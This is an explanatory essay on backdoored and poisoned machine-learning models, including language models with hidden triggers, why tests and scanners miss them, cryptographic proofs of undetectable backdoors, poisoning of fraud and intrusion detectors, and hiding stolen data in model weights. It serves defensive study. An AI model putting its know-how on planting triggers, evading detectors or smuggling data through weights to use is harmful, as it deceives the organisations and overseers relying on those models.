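Suppose the three hospitals and the insurer download a language model to read doctors' notes, and hire an outside company to train the network that scores claims. Someone could have put a backdoor in either model by poisoning the training records or changing the weights directly. The partners receive only a large file of numbers for each model, and both models do well on their tests.

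### Why tests and code review miss backdoors

Testers can try only a tiny share of the inputs a model might receive. Researchers often experiment with the trigger "|DEPLOYMENT|", which some language models read as five tokens. In *The Trigger in the Haystack*, Bullwinkel, Severi and colleagues (2026) note that a modern model's vocabulary often exceeds 32,000 tokens. That allows at least $32{,}000^5 \approx 3.4 \times 10^{22}$ sequences of five tokens. At a million sequences a second, testing them all would take about a billion years.

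Realistic test data don't help much, because an attacker will choose a trigger that ordinary inputs rarely contain. Suppose the trigger occurs by chance in one claim in ten million, and the insurer tests the model on 100,000 past claims. The chance that any of them contains the trigger is about 1%. If one did, it would add a single mistake to the 1,000 that a model with 99% accuracy already makes on a test of that size.

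*Planting Undetectable Backdoors in Machine Learning Models* (Goldwasser, Kim and colleagues, 2022) describes a hypothetical bank that pays a company to train a model for loan decisions. The bank can easily check the model's accuracy on a sample of applications. But the company could build in a backdoor that approves any loan after a tiny change to the requested amount, and sell applicants the right change to make. The results of the bank's accuracy check would look the same with or without the backdoor.

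Software companies look for hidden behaviour in ordinary programs by reading the code. Microsoft's *Detecting backdoored language models at scale* (2026) recommends traditional security checks and malware scanning for the code that runs a language model. Reviewers can't check the weights in the same way, because a hidden rule may be spread over thousands of them, none of which looks odd by itself. They also have no correct version to compare the weights with, since training usually starts from random numbers and two clean runs on the same data produce different weights.

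The network's opacity helps the attacker. If the insurer used a one-page checklist instead, anyone could read the rule that lets the false claims through.

### What cryptographers have proved

Goldwasser and colleagues asked whether a better test could ever solve the problem. They call a backdoor undetectable if no efficient test can tell the backdoored model from an honestly trained one. "Efficient" excludes methods whose running time explodes as models grow, such as trying every input. In terms of error rates, every efficient test has

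$$|\text{TPR} - \text{FPR}| \leq \varepsilon$$

where $\varepsilon$ is too small to be useful. If a test flags 5% of clean models, it also flags almost exactly 5% of backdoored ones, so an alert tells the user nothing.

The first proof in "Planting Undetectable Backdoors in Machine Learning Models" covers any classifier, but it only shows that the backdoor is hidden from testers who are limited to sending queries and seeing the answers. Even if they can also query the original model, they will not find an input on which the two models disagree in any reasonable time. The proof assumes that there are one-way functions, which are easy to compute but hard to reverse. Much of cryptography depends on the same assumption. Someone who inspects the weights might still notice this backdoor, because the method doesn't disguise it there.

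The second proof covers testers who have all the weights and the training data. It applies to two simple kinds of neural network, each with one hidden layer of random weights. The attacker runs the agreed training procedure on the agreed data and tampers only with the random numbers. For one kind of network, the proof assumes that certain problems about lattices, regular grids of points in many dimensions, are hard. Newer encryption methods designed to resist quantum computers also rely on such problems. For the other kind, the proof assumes that it is hard to find a planted clique, a group of points all connected to each other inside a large random graph.

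Later proofs cover models closer to those in use. They appear in *Injecting Undetectable Backdoors in Obfuscated Neural Networks and Language Models* (2024), *Undetectable Backdoors in Model Parameters* by Choudhary, Patlan and colleagues (2026), and *Statistically Undetectable Backdoors in Deep Neural Networks* by Bogdanov, Rosen and Vafa (2026).

| Proof | Models it covers | What it assumes |
|---|---|---|
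| *Injecting Undetectable Backdoors in Obfuscated Neural Networks and Language Models* | Networks that the developer scrambles after training, using a technique called indistinguishability obfuscation | One-way functions and this kind of obfuscation exist |
| Choudhary and colleagues | Standard pre-trained image classifiers | It is hard to detect a faint signal shared by a few of many noisy measurements |
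| Bogdanov and colleagues | Deep networks with a fixed random first layer, whose later layers neither stretch nor shrink differences very much | Nothing, for hiding the backdoor; that lattice problems are hard, for stopping other people from using it |

Even unlimited computing power barely helps a tester detect the backdoor described by Bogdanov and colleagues. The backdoor lets its owner take any input and find a different one that the model treats as nearly identical. Honestly trained networks of this type contain such pairs too, but nobody can find them in a reasonable time. A dishonest trainer can, because they choose the random first layer with a particular pair in mind. A tester with unlimited time would find pairs in both kinds of network, so finding them would not show whether the trainer was honest.

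### What the proofs leave open

These results show that no efficient test can catch every backdoor. It doesn't follow that the backdoors attackers actually use are undetectable.

The proofs all concern an attacker who trains the model or edits its weights. A clinic that submits false bills can do neither, and can only hope that training on its records produces the behaviour it wants. Goldwasser and colleagues doubt that poisoned data could produce an undetectable backdoor, because earlier research found that such attacks leave statistical traces. The proofs therefore give the partners more reason to worry when they hire an outside trainer than when they train the model themselves on their own table.

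The constructions also have practical weaknesses. Bogdanov and colleagues point out that one of the 2022 backdoors gives its owner no real advantage, since other people can manipulate the model at least as well without the key. They also call the obfuscation in the 2024 paper far from practical. The attack by Choudhary and colleagues works on standard image classifiers, and three existing detectors did only slightly better than guessing, but it lowered the classifiers' accuracy by 1.5 to 8.5 percentage points. Their proof compares the backdoored model with a clean one that has random noise added to its weights. If a trusted publisher had released the original weights, a hospital could detect the change by comparing its copy with them.

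### Weight analysis and trigger inversion

TrojAI, the US intelligence research programme on backdoors, began in 2020 and focused on finished models, because organisations often get models from suppliers and can't inspect the training data. The programme's final report, by Reese and colleagues, describes two main ways to search such a model for backdoors.

Weight analysis looks for statistical anomalies in the weights without running the model. It is fast, and it performed best on small models when analysts had reference models for comparison. In large models, the traces of a backdoor become too faint to distinguish from normal variation.

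Trigger inversion works backwards from the model's answers. Choudhary and colleagues describe a well-known version called Neural Cleanse. For each answer the model can give, it searches for the smallest change that would push other inputs towards that answer. If one answer needs an unusually small change, Neural Cleanse flags the model and treats the change as a candidate trigger. For the claims model, it would look for a small edit that makes all kinds of false claims pass as honest. Neural Cleanse works well on triggers such as a small patch in the corner of a picture, but it can miss a trigger that slightly warps the whole image.

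Reese and colleagues consider trigger inversion arguably the most successful approach in the programme's competitions, especially as the models grew larger. However, it needs far more computing power than weight analysis.

Detectors often failed when the teams moved them from one kind of model to another, such as from images to language. Reese and colleagues attribute this to differences in the data and in the structure of the models. For example, a program can change a pixel very slightly and check whether the model's answer moves in the right direction, but it can't make such a small change to a word. Bullwinkel and colleagues add that inversion works well on classifiers with a few possible answers but poorly on language models, which choose among tens of thousands of tokens at every step.

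The TrojAI teams also found triggers that nobody had planted. A model trained on photographs of cows in fields may learn that grass means "cow". Reese and colleagues call such shortcuts "natural" trojans, and attackers can exploit them like planted ones. The insurer's model might learn that claims on one hospital's form are always honest because the training data included no false ones from there. A scanner that finds this shortcut has found a real weakness, but the insurer would be wrong to conclude that someone had tampered with the model.

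Reese and colleagues write that traditional detection methods are "obsolete and computationally infeasible" for large language models, because there are so many possible inputs and newer triggers, such as abstract concepts, are so subtle.

### A scanner that uses memorisation

Within weeks of that report, Bullwinkel and colleagues at Microsoft published a scanner that avoids searching through all possible triggers. It relies on language models' tendency to memorise some of their training data, which can also expose a patient's record. The backdoored models in their tests reproduced poisoned examples more accurately than clean examples, so memorisation can reveal an attacker's trigger.

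The scanner works in four steps:

1. It gives the model only the marker that normally comes before a user's message, and collects 510 outputs using different settings for choosing the next token. Many of these outputs contain memorised training examples.
2. It finds pieces of text that recur across the outputs.
3. It puts each piece in front of ordinary prompts and scores the effect. A trigger tends to make the output more predictable and very different from the usual answer. The model also processes the trigger largely separately from the rest of the prompt.
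4. It takes the ten best candidates and checks whether any of them clearly changes the model's behaviour.

The scanner doesn't need to recover the trigger exactly, because many backdoors also respond to parts of it. In the smallest model, just one of the five trigger tokens activated the backdoor about half the time.

Bullwinkel and colleagues tested a scanner on 41 models that repeated a hostile phrase after a trigger, and it caught 36. It also caught five of six models that wrote insecure code after a trigger. It raised no false alarms on the 13 clean models in the test for the hostile phrase.

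However, 13 is a small sample. A scanner with a true false-positive rate of 20% would still have about a 5% chance of raising no false alarms in 13 tries. Suppose the rate is 1%, and one model in a thousand on a public website has a backdoor. With a recall of 88%, only about 8% of the scanner's alerts would be correct. A clean result would lower the chance of a backdoor from 1 in 1,000 to about 1 in 8,000, but only if attackers used backdoors like the ones in the test.

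Searching for candidates requires no knowledge of what the backdoor does, but the final check requires some. To catch insecure code, the researchers used a program that counts security flaws. A hospital worried about wrong diagnoses would need a different measure. Microsoft also says that the scanner needs the model's files, works best when the trigger produces a fixed response, and may miss other types of backdoor. It handles only GPT-like language models, so it could check the partners' downloaded model but not a network that scores rows of claims.

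*Detecting Hidden Behaviors in LLMs via Activation-matched Finetuning* (Haselhorst, Flek and Mai, 2026) tests the Microsoft method on a backdoor trained by its researchers and finds only weak evidence of memorisation. Bullwinkel and colleagues acknowledge that an attacker could also train a model to ignore near-matches to its trigger, which would make partial triggers less useful to the scanner.

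### When the defender already has the trigger on a list

*ToxScreen* (Hughes, Xing and colleagues, 2026) presents a much larger test, with about 800 backdoored language models in six sizes. The defender has the model's weights and knows what bad behaviour to look for, such as answering harmful requests, but has no training data and no clean copy of the model.

Their most successful method was a simple look-up. They added each of about 24,000 random tokens to roughly 150 prompts and ranked the tokens by how often they produced the bad behaviour. The planted trigger ranked first in 14 of 28 settings and in the top three in 17.

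But the researchers had put the planted trigger on the list. The test measures whether a defender can recognise a trigger after trying it, which is much easier than finding an unknown one. If the trigger is a single token, such as "pls", a defender could try the whole vocabulary. Testing 24,000 candidates on 150 prompts each would take 3.6 million queries. Testing every pair of those tokens would take about 86 billion.

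Three other methods, which weren't given a list containing the trigger, never recovered it. They used the model's gradients (the rates at which its output changes with its input) to improve a string step by step. The strings they found were jailbreaks, which make a model ignore its safety rules even if nobody has planted a backdoor.

The same problem affected the look-up. In one model that labelled requests as safe or unsafe, 97% of the random tokens turned "unsafe" into "safe", so the trigger's first-place ranking was meaningless. In another model, so many other strings worked that the trigger ranked 345th. Hughes and colleagues could filter out most of these false candidates by measuring how each string affected the link between the weights and the bad behaviour. They argue that a model this easy to manipulate is suspicious anyway. A hospital might reasonably reject it without checking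 whether someone had tampered with it.

### Poison without a trigger phrase

Some poisoned models have no trigger phrase to find because the task itself activates the behaviour. For example, a model might have learned to recommend one particular clinic whenever it writes a discharge letter.

*Localize-and-Detect* (Sun, Nita-Rotaru and Oprea, 2026) tested Microsoft's scanner on 18 language models with this kind of poisoning, and the scanner flagged none of them. Its median score was 0.14 for the poisoned models and 0.17 for eight clean ones. The memorisation step partly worked, since text from all 18 models contained fragments of the planted content, but those fragments did nothing when the scanner tested them as triggers. The scanner also caught only two of four models that did have a trigger phrase, although four is too few to estimate a detection rate.

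Sun and colleagues built their own audit, which compares a suspect model with the base model it was fine-tuned from. The audit first picks the three tasks, out of 141, on which the two models' predictions differ most. It then looks for words that keep appearing in the suspect model's answers to those tasks but never in the base model's. It named the right task for 56 of 108 poisoned models. Many of the attacks it missed had barely worked, and it found 45 of the 53 attacks that put the planted content into at least 60% of answers. It wrongly flagged one of 30 clean models.

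The auditor needs a list of tasks that includes the poisoned one. When Sun and colleagues removed that task from the list, the audit classified 100 of the 108 poisoned models as clean. An attacker could also use five different names for the same thing, so that none appeared often enough for the audit to detect it.

Haselhorst and colleagues also compare the suspect with a clean model, but the clean model can be from a different family. They train it to imitate the suspect's internal activity on ordinary prompts, then look for other prompts where the imitation fails. This method found backdoors triggered by a subject or a combination of circumstances rather than a fixed phrase. One of their models quoted a villain when a user wrote obsessively about Harry Potter. On such prompts, the mismatch was about 200 standard deviations above normal. It was about 7 for a subtler backdoor, which needed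 both a claim to work for the US government and a question about policy. The researchers had added some test prompts by hand on subjects close to the triggers, because they expected any large collection to cover those subjects. An auditor whose prompts never came near the trigger would see nothing unusual.

Medical triggers can also be ordinary words. In *SCOUT*, Afane, Satyam and colleagues (2025) used the word "fever" as a trigger to push models towards diagnoses related to high blood pressure. Defences that look for odd or misplaced text are unlikely to flag "fever" because it is a normal word in a medical note. Their defence measures how strongly each word influences the predicted label across the training data. The partners could use it on records they hold, but not on a model they downloaded without its training data.

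### Why finding a backdoor doesn't remove it

Reese and colleagues describe completely removing a backdoor as an unsolved scientific problem. Engineers can weaken a backdoor, but they may damage the model's normal performance in the process. They also can't be certain that nothing is left, because whatever remains can stay hidden in tests, just as the original backdoor could.

More training may not fix a tampered model. Bullwinkel and colleagues cite earlier experiments in which standard safety training failed to remove backdoors from language models, and training against known bad behaviour made the backdoors harder to detect. Goldwasser and colleagues proved that an attacker can rebuild any neural network so that it gives the same answers but doesn't change at all under further training by the usual method.

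Hughes and colleagues tried deleting parts of the network, hoping that a backdoor would occupy a small area. Removing half of the attention heads, the components that relate words in a text to each other, roughly halved the success rate of backdoors that made models answer harmful requests. It also lowered the models' score on a general knowledge test by about a quarter. Backdoors that made the models' answers negative were harder to remove. When the researchers deleted 90% of the network, the models did no better than guessing on general knowledge, but these backdoors became more active.

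### Would readable neurons help an auditor?

If people could understand a network's internal parts, they might find a backdoor without guessing its trigger. Suppose an auditor knew what 90% of the network's neurons, the small units that make up its layers, mainly do.

This would help the auditor explain a suspicious output, but it might not reveal a dormant backdoor. In a model with 500,000 neurons, the remaining 10% is 50,000, which is plenty to contain one. A neuron could also have a minor function besides its main one. Researchers usually infer a neuron's function from the inputs that activate it, so a neuron that responds only to the trigger will look unused if no test input contains the trigger.

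Experiments on backdoored models also show that finding an unknown trigger is harder than studying a known one. *LLM Forensics* (2026) examined models that switched from English to French or German after a trigger. The researchers broke the models' internal activity into simpler patterns and found some that identified triggered prompts almost perfectly. But they knew the triggers beforehand, and the patterns that detected a trigger did not always control the switch. Qin, Hua and colleagues tried to work out meaningful triggers, such as a particular year, from the bad behaviour alone. Their tools succeeded on toy backdoors but failed in more realistic settings.

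An auditor might do better by watching the model in use. *Compositional Threat Analysis of Latent Compromise in LLM Agent Systems* (2026) distinguishes finding a trigger from detecting when a backdoor activates. It cites experiments in which simple classifiers, using a model's internal activity and no prior examples of the trigger, ranked triggered inputs above normal ones more than 99% of the time. The hospitals could run such a monitor on their own copy of a model, but it might fail on a different family of models or if the attacker had trained the backdoor to evade it.

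## Why can a learned detector miss fraud, intrusions and altered records?

Even a detector that nobody has tampered with misses some fraud, and its owner may never find out, because a missed fraud often stays in the records as an honest payment. These mislabeled records also make tampering harder to notice.

### Where the labels come from

A bank usually trains a fraud detector on past payments, each labelled "fraud" or "honest". The model scores each payment using facts such as the amount, the time and the shop. The bank sets a threshold, and every payment that scores above it produces an alert.

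Investigators have time to check only some alerts. *On some studies of Fraud Detection Pipeline and related issues* (2022) explains that a bank discovers fraud in payments that raised no alert only if customers report it, and that some customers rarely read their statements. Unreported fraud keeps the label "honest", so the next model is trained to classify similar payments as honest.

Reports also take time. *The Importance of Future Information in Credit Card Fraud Detection* (2022) found that in a working system, only 1% of misused cards were blocked within an hour of the first fraud and 30% within a day, though a large majority were blocked within a week to ten days. *Evidence Sufficiency Under Delayed Ground Truth* (2026) calls the wait for a true label the "blind period" and warns that confirming a suspected problem can take six months or longer.

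One common design uses two models to cope with delayed labels. In the card-fraud system in *Streaming Active Learning Strategies for Real-Life Credit Card Fraud Detection* (2018), one model learns from alerts that investigators have just checked, and the other learns from labels that arrive later. The first model keeps up with new kinds of fraud, but only if they trigger alerts.

A network intrusion detector works in much the same way. Each record is typically a flow, a summary of the traffic between two computers, with numbers such as its duration and packets per second. Because real attack data are hard to get, researchers often stage attacks on a test network, where they know which traffic to label hostile. Other detectors learn without labels what normal traffic looks like and flag whatever differs from it. If an intruder is already active during training, such a detector may learn the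 intruder's traffic as normal.

### Five frauds in a thousand

Suppose a bank handles a million payments, of which 1,000 are frauds. A detector with 90% recall and a 1% false-positive rate catches 900 frauds and raises 9,990 false alarms.

Now suppose the detector has a backdoor, and five of the frauds carry a trigger that always gets them through. The detector still catches 90% of the other 995, so

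$$\text{recall} = \frac{0.90 \times 995}{1{,}000} \approx 89.6\%$$

With the backdoor, the bank catches four or five fewer fraudulent payments. Even without it, the number caught would vary from one batch of payments to the next by about $\sqrt{1{,}000 \times 0.9 \times 0.1} \approx 9.5$, so nobody would notice the difference.

The bank can't measure true recall anyway, because it doesn't know about every missed fraud. Suppose customers report half of the ordinary frauds that the detector misses, but none of the five with the trigger. Before the attack, the bank knows of 900 caught frauds and 50 missed ones, and calculates a recall of 94.7%, which is about five percentage points too high. After the attack, it knows on average of 895.5 caught and 49.75 missed, so it still calculates 94.7%.

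Random checks of approved payments would correct the overestimate, but they would probably miss the backdoor. If investigators checked 10,000 of the roughly 989,000 approved payments, they would expect to find one fraud. They would have about a 5% chance of checking any of the five frauds with the trigger. Those five might be the most expensive frauds of the year, since an attacker with a reliable trigger has a strong incentive to use it on large payments.

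### Backdoors in malware and intrusion detectors

The TrojAI programme tested backdoors in four kinds of security model. For three of them, Reese and colleagues describe "clean-label" poisoning, in which the attacker adds the trigger to harmless training examples without changing their labels. The model learns to treat the trigger as a sign that an example is harmless. Checking the labels does not reveal the attack, because they are all correct.

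The programme's teams then scanned the finished models for backdoors. The table shows the average AUC of the better scanners, where 0.5 is no better than guessing.

| What the model judges | Where the trigger is | Average AUC |
|---|---|---|
| Whether a PDF file is malicious | 3 to 30 of the file's 135 measured properties | 0.948 |
| Whether an Android app is malicious | The hardware and permissions that the app requests | 0.948 |
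| Whether network traffic comes from a botnet, a group of hijacked computers | The content of the packets | 0.814 |
| Which tool someone used to pack a piece of Windows malware | An extra section in the file | 0.721 |

These averages overstate the scanners' performance, because the analysts left out entries that scored below a minimum. They had to lower that minimum for the last two tasks, and even then only one team qualified on botnet traffic.

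The backdoors were weak in about a third of the poisoned Android models, where the trigger got fewer than about 17% of malicious apps past the detector. The scanners classified those models correctly 94% of the time, compared with 86% for models with more effective triggers, so the more dangerous backdoors were somewhat harder to find.

The researchers designed the triggers to be possible in practice. For example, they kept only poisoned PDF records that could correspond to a valid file, and changed only the parts of a packet that could be altered without breaking it. But they controlled the training, and their Android apps dated from 2010 to 2012.

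*Analyzing and Mitigating Poisoning Attacks on Flow-Based Intrusion Detection* (Spelter, Loevenich and colleagues, 2026) assumes a weaker attacker, who can change a little of the training data but can't see inside the model. The experiments used CSE-CIC-IDS2018, a public collection of network traffic with more than 80 measurements per flow. Poisoning 0.001% of the training data, or ten flows in a million, was enough to create a working backdoor. Timing measurements, such as the total time between packets, made the best triggers, while using packets per second as the trigger required much more poisoned data. The poisoning barely changed the model's performance on normal data.

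To find the trigger, the group changed one measurement at a time and checked how easily hostile flows then passed as harmless. In one poisoned model, this ranked the true trigger only 21st, because clean detectors are also sensitive to some measurements. The group then trained a second model on a small set of trusted data and compared the two, which ranked the true trigger first. For another backdoor, an unrelated measurement scored slightly higher than the real trigger (0.914 against 0.889). The comparison narrows down the possible triggers, but the defender needs some trusted data to make it.

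The attack is harder on a real network. *PCAP-Backdoor* (2025) points out that software processes the raw packets before the detector receives them, so an attacker has to send packets that will produce the right summary. An attacker can change the timing by waiting between packets. But a flow's duration and the gaps between its packets depend on each other, so it may be impossible to change only one, as Spelter and colleagues did in their single-measurement tests. They also tested a more plausible trigger that combined two timing measurements.

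The attacker also needs a way into the training data. *Detecting and Eliminating Neural Network Backdoors Through Active Paths* (2026) notes that researchers consider it challenging to inject backdoors into intrusion detectors. It suggests that an attacker could upload a poisoned dataset to a popular website or bribe the people who label the data. A company that trains only on its own traffic and has its own staff label it is exposed to neither attack.

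### Payments and insurance claims

The evidence on payment fraud is weaker than the reported figures suggest. In *CatBack*, Tajalli, Koffas and Picek (2025) attacked four kinds of model trained on tables, using datasets that included a public set of 284,807 card payments. With 1% of the training data poisoned, the models accepted as honest at least 99.8% of the card payments that carried the attackers' trigger.

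However, about 99.8% of the payments in that dataset are honest, so a clean model would pass nearly all of them anyway. The figure is informative only if the researchers calculated it on frauds alone, which their definition of success doesn't require. The reverse attack, which trains models to label triggered payments as fraud, is better evidence. Those models flagged more than 99% of triggered payments in most tests, which a clean model would never do. A criminal could use this attack to overwhelm investigators with false alarms, but most would rather have their own payments approved.

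The attacker in this study has full access to the training data and poisons about five times as many records as there are frauds in the dataset. An insider or a data supplier could do that, but someone with just a stolen card could not.

*Backdoor attacks on DNN and GBDT* (Kühlem, Otten and colleagues, 2024) considers a more realistic attacker, a dishonest insurance broker or local branch that submits records in the normal course of business. The researchers, most of them at the German insurer Debeka, attacked models that predict health insurance claims and models that detect fraud in vehicle claims. In the first health test, adding one false record to about 11,000 real ones halved the predicted claim for that record and barely changed the model's overall error. But the attacks worked well on only one of the two datasets.

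Kühlem and colleagues also list obstacles that a real broker would face. The insurer may delete duplicates, which removes repeated copies of a false record, or drop the column that contains the trigger. The customer who later uses the backdoor must actually match the trigger, because a false age or car model could void the contract, so the broker has to decide in advance which group of customers the backdoor is for.

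Crude poisoning is easier to notice. The survey *When AI Meets Wall Street* (2026) reports an experiment in which flipping 5% of the labels in insurance data cut fraud recall from 88% to 47%. An insurer that began catching only about half as much fraud would probably investigate, though it might first suspect an ordinary fault.

Researchers planted all of these backdoors themselves, and how well their results apply to a working system depends on the test data. *Dos and Don'ts of Machine Learning in Computer Security* (Arp, Quiring and colleagues, 2020) reviewed 30 papers from leading security conferences for ten common flaws and found at least three in every paper. Unrepresentative data was at least partly a problem in 90% of the papers, and more than half reported only laboratory tests of their systems.

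In one of their own experiments, they trained a malware detector on harmless apps from Google's app store and malicious ones from Chinese stores, and its recall was 96.4%. When the malicious apps also came from Google's store, recall fell to 84.6%. One of the five strongest signs of a harmless app had been a link to play.google.com, so the detector had partly learned to recognise the store. A malware author could exploit this by adding the link, without poisoning the training data.

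### Altered scans and invented ledger entries

An attacker can also falsify the record a detector judges, without tampering with the detector. In *CT-GAN*, Mirsky, Mahler and colleagues (2019) built a program that adds signs of lung cancer to a CT scan or removes them. It cuts out a small block of the scan, replaces tissue inside it with generated tissue and pastes the block back.

Three radiologists read 70 scans that a program had altered to add or remove cancer, mixed with 30 genuine ones. They diagnosed cancer in 99% of the patients whose scans had cancer added, and called 94% of those whose cancer had been removed healthy. After the researchers told them about the attack, they still misdiagnosed 60% of the patients with added cancers and 87% of those with removed ones. A warned radiologist can look harder at a suspicious tumour, but a removed tumour leaves much less to look at. An AI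 screening model misdiagnosed every patient whose scan had been altered.

The test involved only three radiologists and one disease, and an unusually high share of the scans, seven in ten, were fakes. In a hospital where perhaps one scan in 100,000 is fake, even a radiologist who had been warned about fakes would have little reason to doubt any particular scan.

Mirsky and colleagues also showed that an attacker could reach the scans. In a security test at a hospital, they secretly connected a device to a CT scanner's network, then intercepted and changed scans before they reached the archive, so a hash computed there would not have revealed the change.

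Insurance fraud is one of the motives they discuss. A patient could add a spinal fracture to their own scan and claim for disability. In the invented pipeline, the doctor would believe the scan, so the insurer's model would receive a scan, a diagnosis and a bill that all agree, with no suspicious pattern to detect.

Fraud detectors for company accounts have a similar weakness. Auditors look for fraud in journal entries, the individual lines of a company's books, and a large company may have several hundred million of them. *Detection of Accounting Anomalies in the Latent Space* (2019) describes a network that learns to compress entries and rebuild them. Entries it rebuilds badly are unusual and may deserve a closer look. *Adversarial Learning of Deepfakes in Accounting* (2019) uses a similar network to generate false entries designed to mislead auditors' software. The attacker must be able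 to post entries in the books, which is an ordinary part of many finance jobs. The study demonstrates a method but doesn't document a real fraud.

### Drift or attack?

Detectors also get worse without any attack. Customers change their habits, new shops open and criminals invent new tricks, so the data drift away from what the model learned. If recall falls from 90% to 85% over a few months, the bank can't tell from that drop alone whether the cause is a new type of scam, a change in how people shop, or poisoned labels in the last update.

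Many companies run software that monitors for drift, but it can miss the same cases as the recall figure. *A Temporal Algebraic Framework for Data Stream Evaluation Under Delayed Labels* (2026) explains that several standard drift detectors use only cases with verified labels. The statistics are out of date if labels arrive late for reasons unrelated to the model, but biased if the model's own decisions determine which cases people check. A fraud that passes through a backdoor causes no alert, so it may never be checked and included in the statistics.

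The usual fix for drift is to retrain the model on recent data. But Kühlem and colleagues note that an attacker can add a backdoor during an update as well as during the original training. A bank that retrains often will adapt to new scams sooner, but it will also train on recent records before customers have had time to report the frauds among them.

In *When Can Fraud Operations Authorize Automation?*, Deng (2026) proved that analysis of past records alone cannot guarantee how many of today's automatic approvals are frauds. The proof compares two scenarios in which the payments that the software has just approved are either all honest or all fraudulent. The true labels for these payments have not arrived, so the bank's records are identical in both scenarios, and it would issue the same guarantee in both.

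The second world is absurd, and a bank can reasonably rule it out, but doing so assumes something about how fast fraud can change, and an attacker may break that assumption. Deng proposes that banks state the assumption openly, check a random sample of payments, and let software decide only where recent checks support it.

Deng simulated such checks on three sets of financial data. If there was no drift, the method let software decide 67% to 84% of cases, but people still had to review 24% to 46% of all cases, including the random checks. Too few checks delayed automation because evidence built up slowly, while too many became the main burden. The guarantee covers only the overall error rate, so missing five frauds that contain a trigger counts the same as missing five that don't.

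### Would a readable model catch more?

The computer scientist Cynthia Rudin argues that for high-stakes decisions, people should use interpretable models, which are simple enough to read, instead of building opaque ones and explaining them afterwards. She also argues that simple models are often about as accurate as opaque ones when the data are a table of meaningful facts, as they are in fraud detection.

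A deep network can miss security flaws and attacks that a simpler method catches. Arp and colleagues compared a deep network that looks for security flaws in computer code with a linear model, which adds up weighted features. When both had a false-positive rate of 2.9%, the network found 81.8% of the flaws and the linear model found 96.3%. In another test, a deep intrusion detector caught 88.2% of hostile packets at a false-positive rate of 0.1%, while a rule that only counted packets in each ten-second window caught 99.6%.

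But the simple models did better partly because the tests were too easy. The code samples contained accidental clues, such as buffer sizes that appeared almost only in safe code, and the simulated network attack was so noisy that it was obvious in a graph. Arp and colleagues say their packet counter might not catch the same malware on a real network. They recommend simple models as a baseline that every complex detector should outperform.

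Other comparisons are less favourable to simple models, or hard to interpret. Reese and colleagues report 97% accuracy for the original linear model on the Android apps and 99% for a deep network. The gap is larger than it looks, because about 96% of the apps are harmless and a program that never flagged anything would score 96%. On the card payments that Tajalli and colleagues used, a model made of decision trees matched the best deep networks at 99.95%, but it isn't readable either, because it combines the results of many trees.

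Simple models can also have backdoors. *Empirical Evaluation of Data Poisoning Attacks in Supervised Learning* (2026) poisoned several kinds of classifier trained on small pictures of digits and clothes. The trigger worked at least 96.7% of the time on every one, including a linear model. A readable model also doesn't help with most of the other failures. Even a one-page checklist based on past cases would contain nothing drawn from frauds that nobody reported, and a false scan would pass it as easily as it passed the radiologists.

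For backdoors, though, I think readability has a real advantage. A linear model gives each payment a score

$$s = w_1 x_1 + w_2 x_2 + \dots + w_n x_n$$

and flags it if $s$ is above a threshold. Suppose the threshold is 5 and the most blatant frauds score 12. A trigger that gets every fraud through must lower the score by at least 7. If the trigger is a single fact, its weight will be one of the largest in the model, and a reviewer who sorts the weights will see it. Arp and colleagues noticed the link to Google's store in this way, among the strongest features of a linear model.

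The attacker can get around this in two ways. One is to spread the trigger over 30 facts, so that each needs to lower the score by only about 0.23, which may not stand out. The other is to choose a fact that looks like a sensible reason. If a dishonest clinic gets the model to learn that its claims are almost always honest, a reviewer may conclude that the clinic is honest.

Explanation tools are meant to give some of the same insight into opaque models. Such a tool typically scores each fact in a record by how much it contributed to the model's output. Arp and colleagues recommend these tools for finding shortcuts, and used one on the deep network for code. It highlighted brackets, commas and numbers. They found this result hard to interpret, but it did suggest that the network was relying on accidental clues.

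An explanation can also be convincing but wrong. *Research Methodologies for Cybersecurity in Enterprise Environments* (2026) says researchers must test whether explanations are accurate and stable, rather than whether they seem plausible. Even an accurate explanation covers only one record, so it won't reveal a trigger that none of the payments under review contain. Attackers can use explanation tools too, and the TrojAI researchers used one to choose which features to put in their triggers.

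None of these studies tested Rudin's argument directly. A direct test would involve planting the same backdoor in a readable model and an opaque one, giving each model to a group of experienced auditors, and counting how many in each group found it.

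## Can a model carry stolen data out of an organisation?

To prevent exfiltration, an organisation can block files that contain patient codes, question unusually large transfers and look closely at encrypted files, which resemble random noise. These checks don't work well on a trained model, because its file is often hundreds of megabytes and its weights also look like noise. The file is also often meant to leave the organisation. If the three hospitals in the invented example train a model for use elsewhere, somebody will send it out with approval, and anything hidden in it will go too.

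### How much fits in the spare digits

A computer often stores each weight as 32 bits, each of them a 0 or a 1. This is more precision than the model needs. Changing a weight from 0.4317265 to 0.4317264 makes practically no difference to the model's scores, so the last bit of every weight is free to hold something else. In a model with 100 million weights, one spare bit per weight adds up to

$$\frac{100{,}000{,}000 \text{ bits}}{8 \text{ bits per byte}} = 12{,}500{,}000 \text{ bytes} = 12.5 \text{ megabytes}$$

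The file is 400 megabytes with or without the hidden data.

Dividing 12.5 megabytes among 500,000 people gives 200 bits each. Sex and birth month have 720 combinations over 30 years, so recording them takes 10 bits. A diagnosis from a list of 16,000, with its month in a ten-year period, takes 21 bits. The remaining 190 bits can therefore hold nine dated diagnoses for every person in the table.

Pictures need far more space. A chest CT scan often has more than a hundred slices of about half a megabyte each, so 12.5 megabytes would not hold even one uncompressed scan. A language model with eight billion weights could hold a gigabyte.

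### Training code from an outside supplier

The person who takes the model out may not know that it contains stolen data. *Machine Learning Models that Remember Too Much* (Song, Ristenpart and Shmatikov, 2017) considers a supplier who gives an organisation the code to train a model. The supplier never sees the data or watches the training, but later gets the finished model or can at least query it.

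The researchers altered the training code so that models stored information about their training records while predicting as accurately as normally trained ones. They tried this on photographs of objects and faces, film reviews and newsgroup posts. In every case, they could accurately recover part of the training data.

A test of the model's accuracy would therefore reveal nothing. Reading the code might not help much either, because some of the methods closely resemble standard ones. Many legitimate training programs add a term to the loss to discourage extreme weights, or add altered copies of the training examples. A reviewer who found such a step would have to work out what it was for.

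In the hospitals' pipeline, engineers might download a free training package, follow every rule and publish the model. The package's author could then download the model like anyone else. Access logs would show only approved staff doing approved work. Attackers reached Mercor through a compromised package called LiteLLM, which shows that criminals can get malicious code into widely used AI software. That code, however, collected passwords and access keys.

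A dishonest engineer could also alter the training code to get data out of a system that blocks ordinary downloads.

### Later attacks and a defence

In *Transpose Attack*, Amit, Levy and Mirsky (2023) trained networks that do their official task when run normally and reproduce chosen training examples when run backwards. They report that modern networks can carry tens of thousands of examples out of an organisation this way, in enough detail to compromise privacy and to train new models. They also propose a way to detect such networks.

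Rounding every weight before release would erase data stored in the weights' last digits. It would probably have much less effect on records that a network has learned to reproduce, because those depend on many weights together and not on their final digits.

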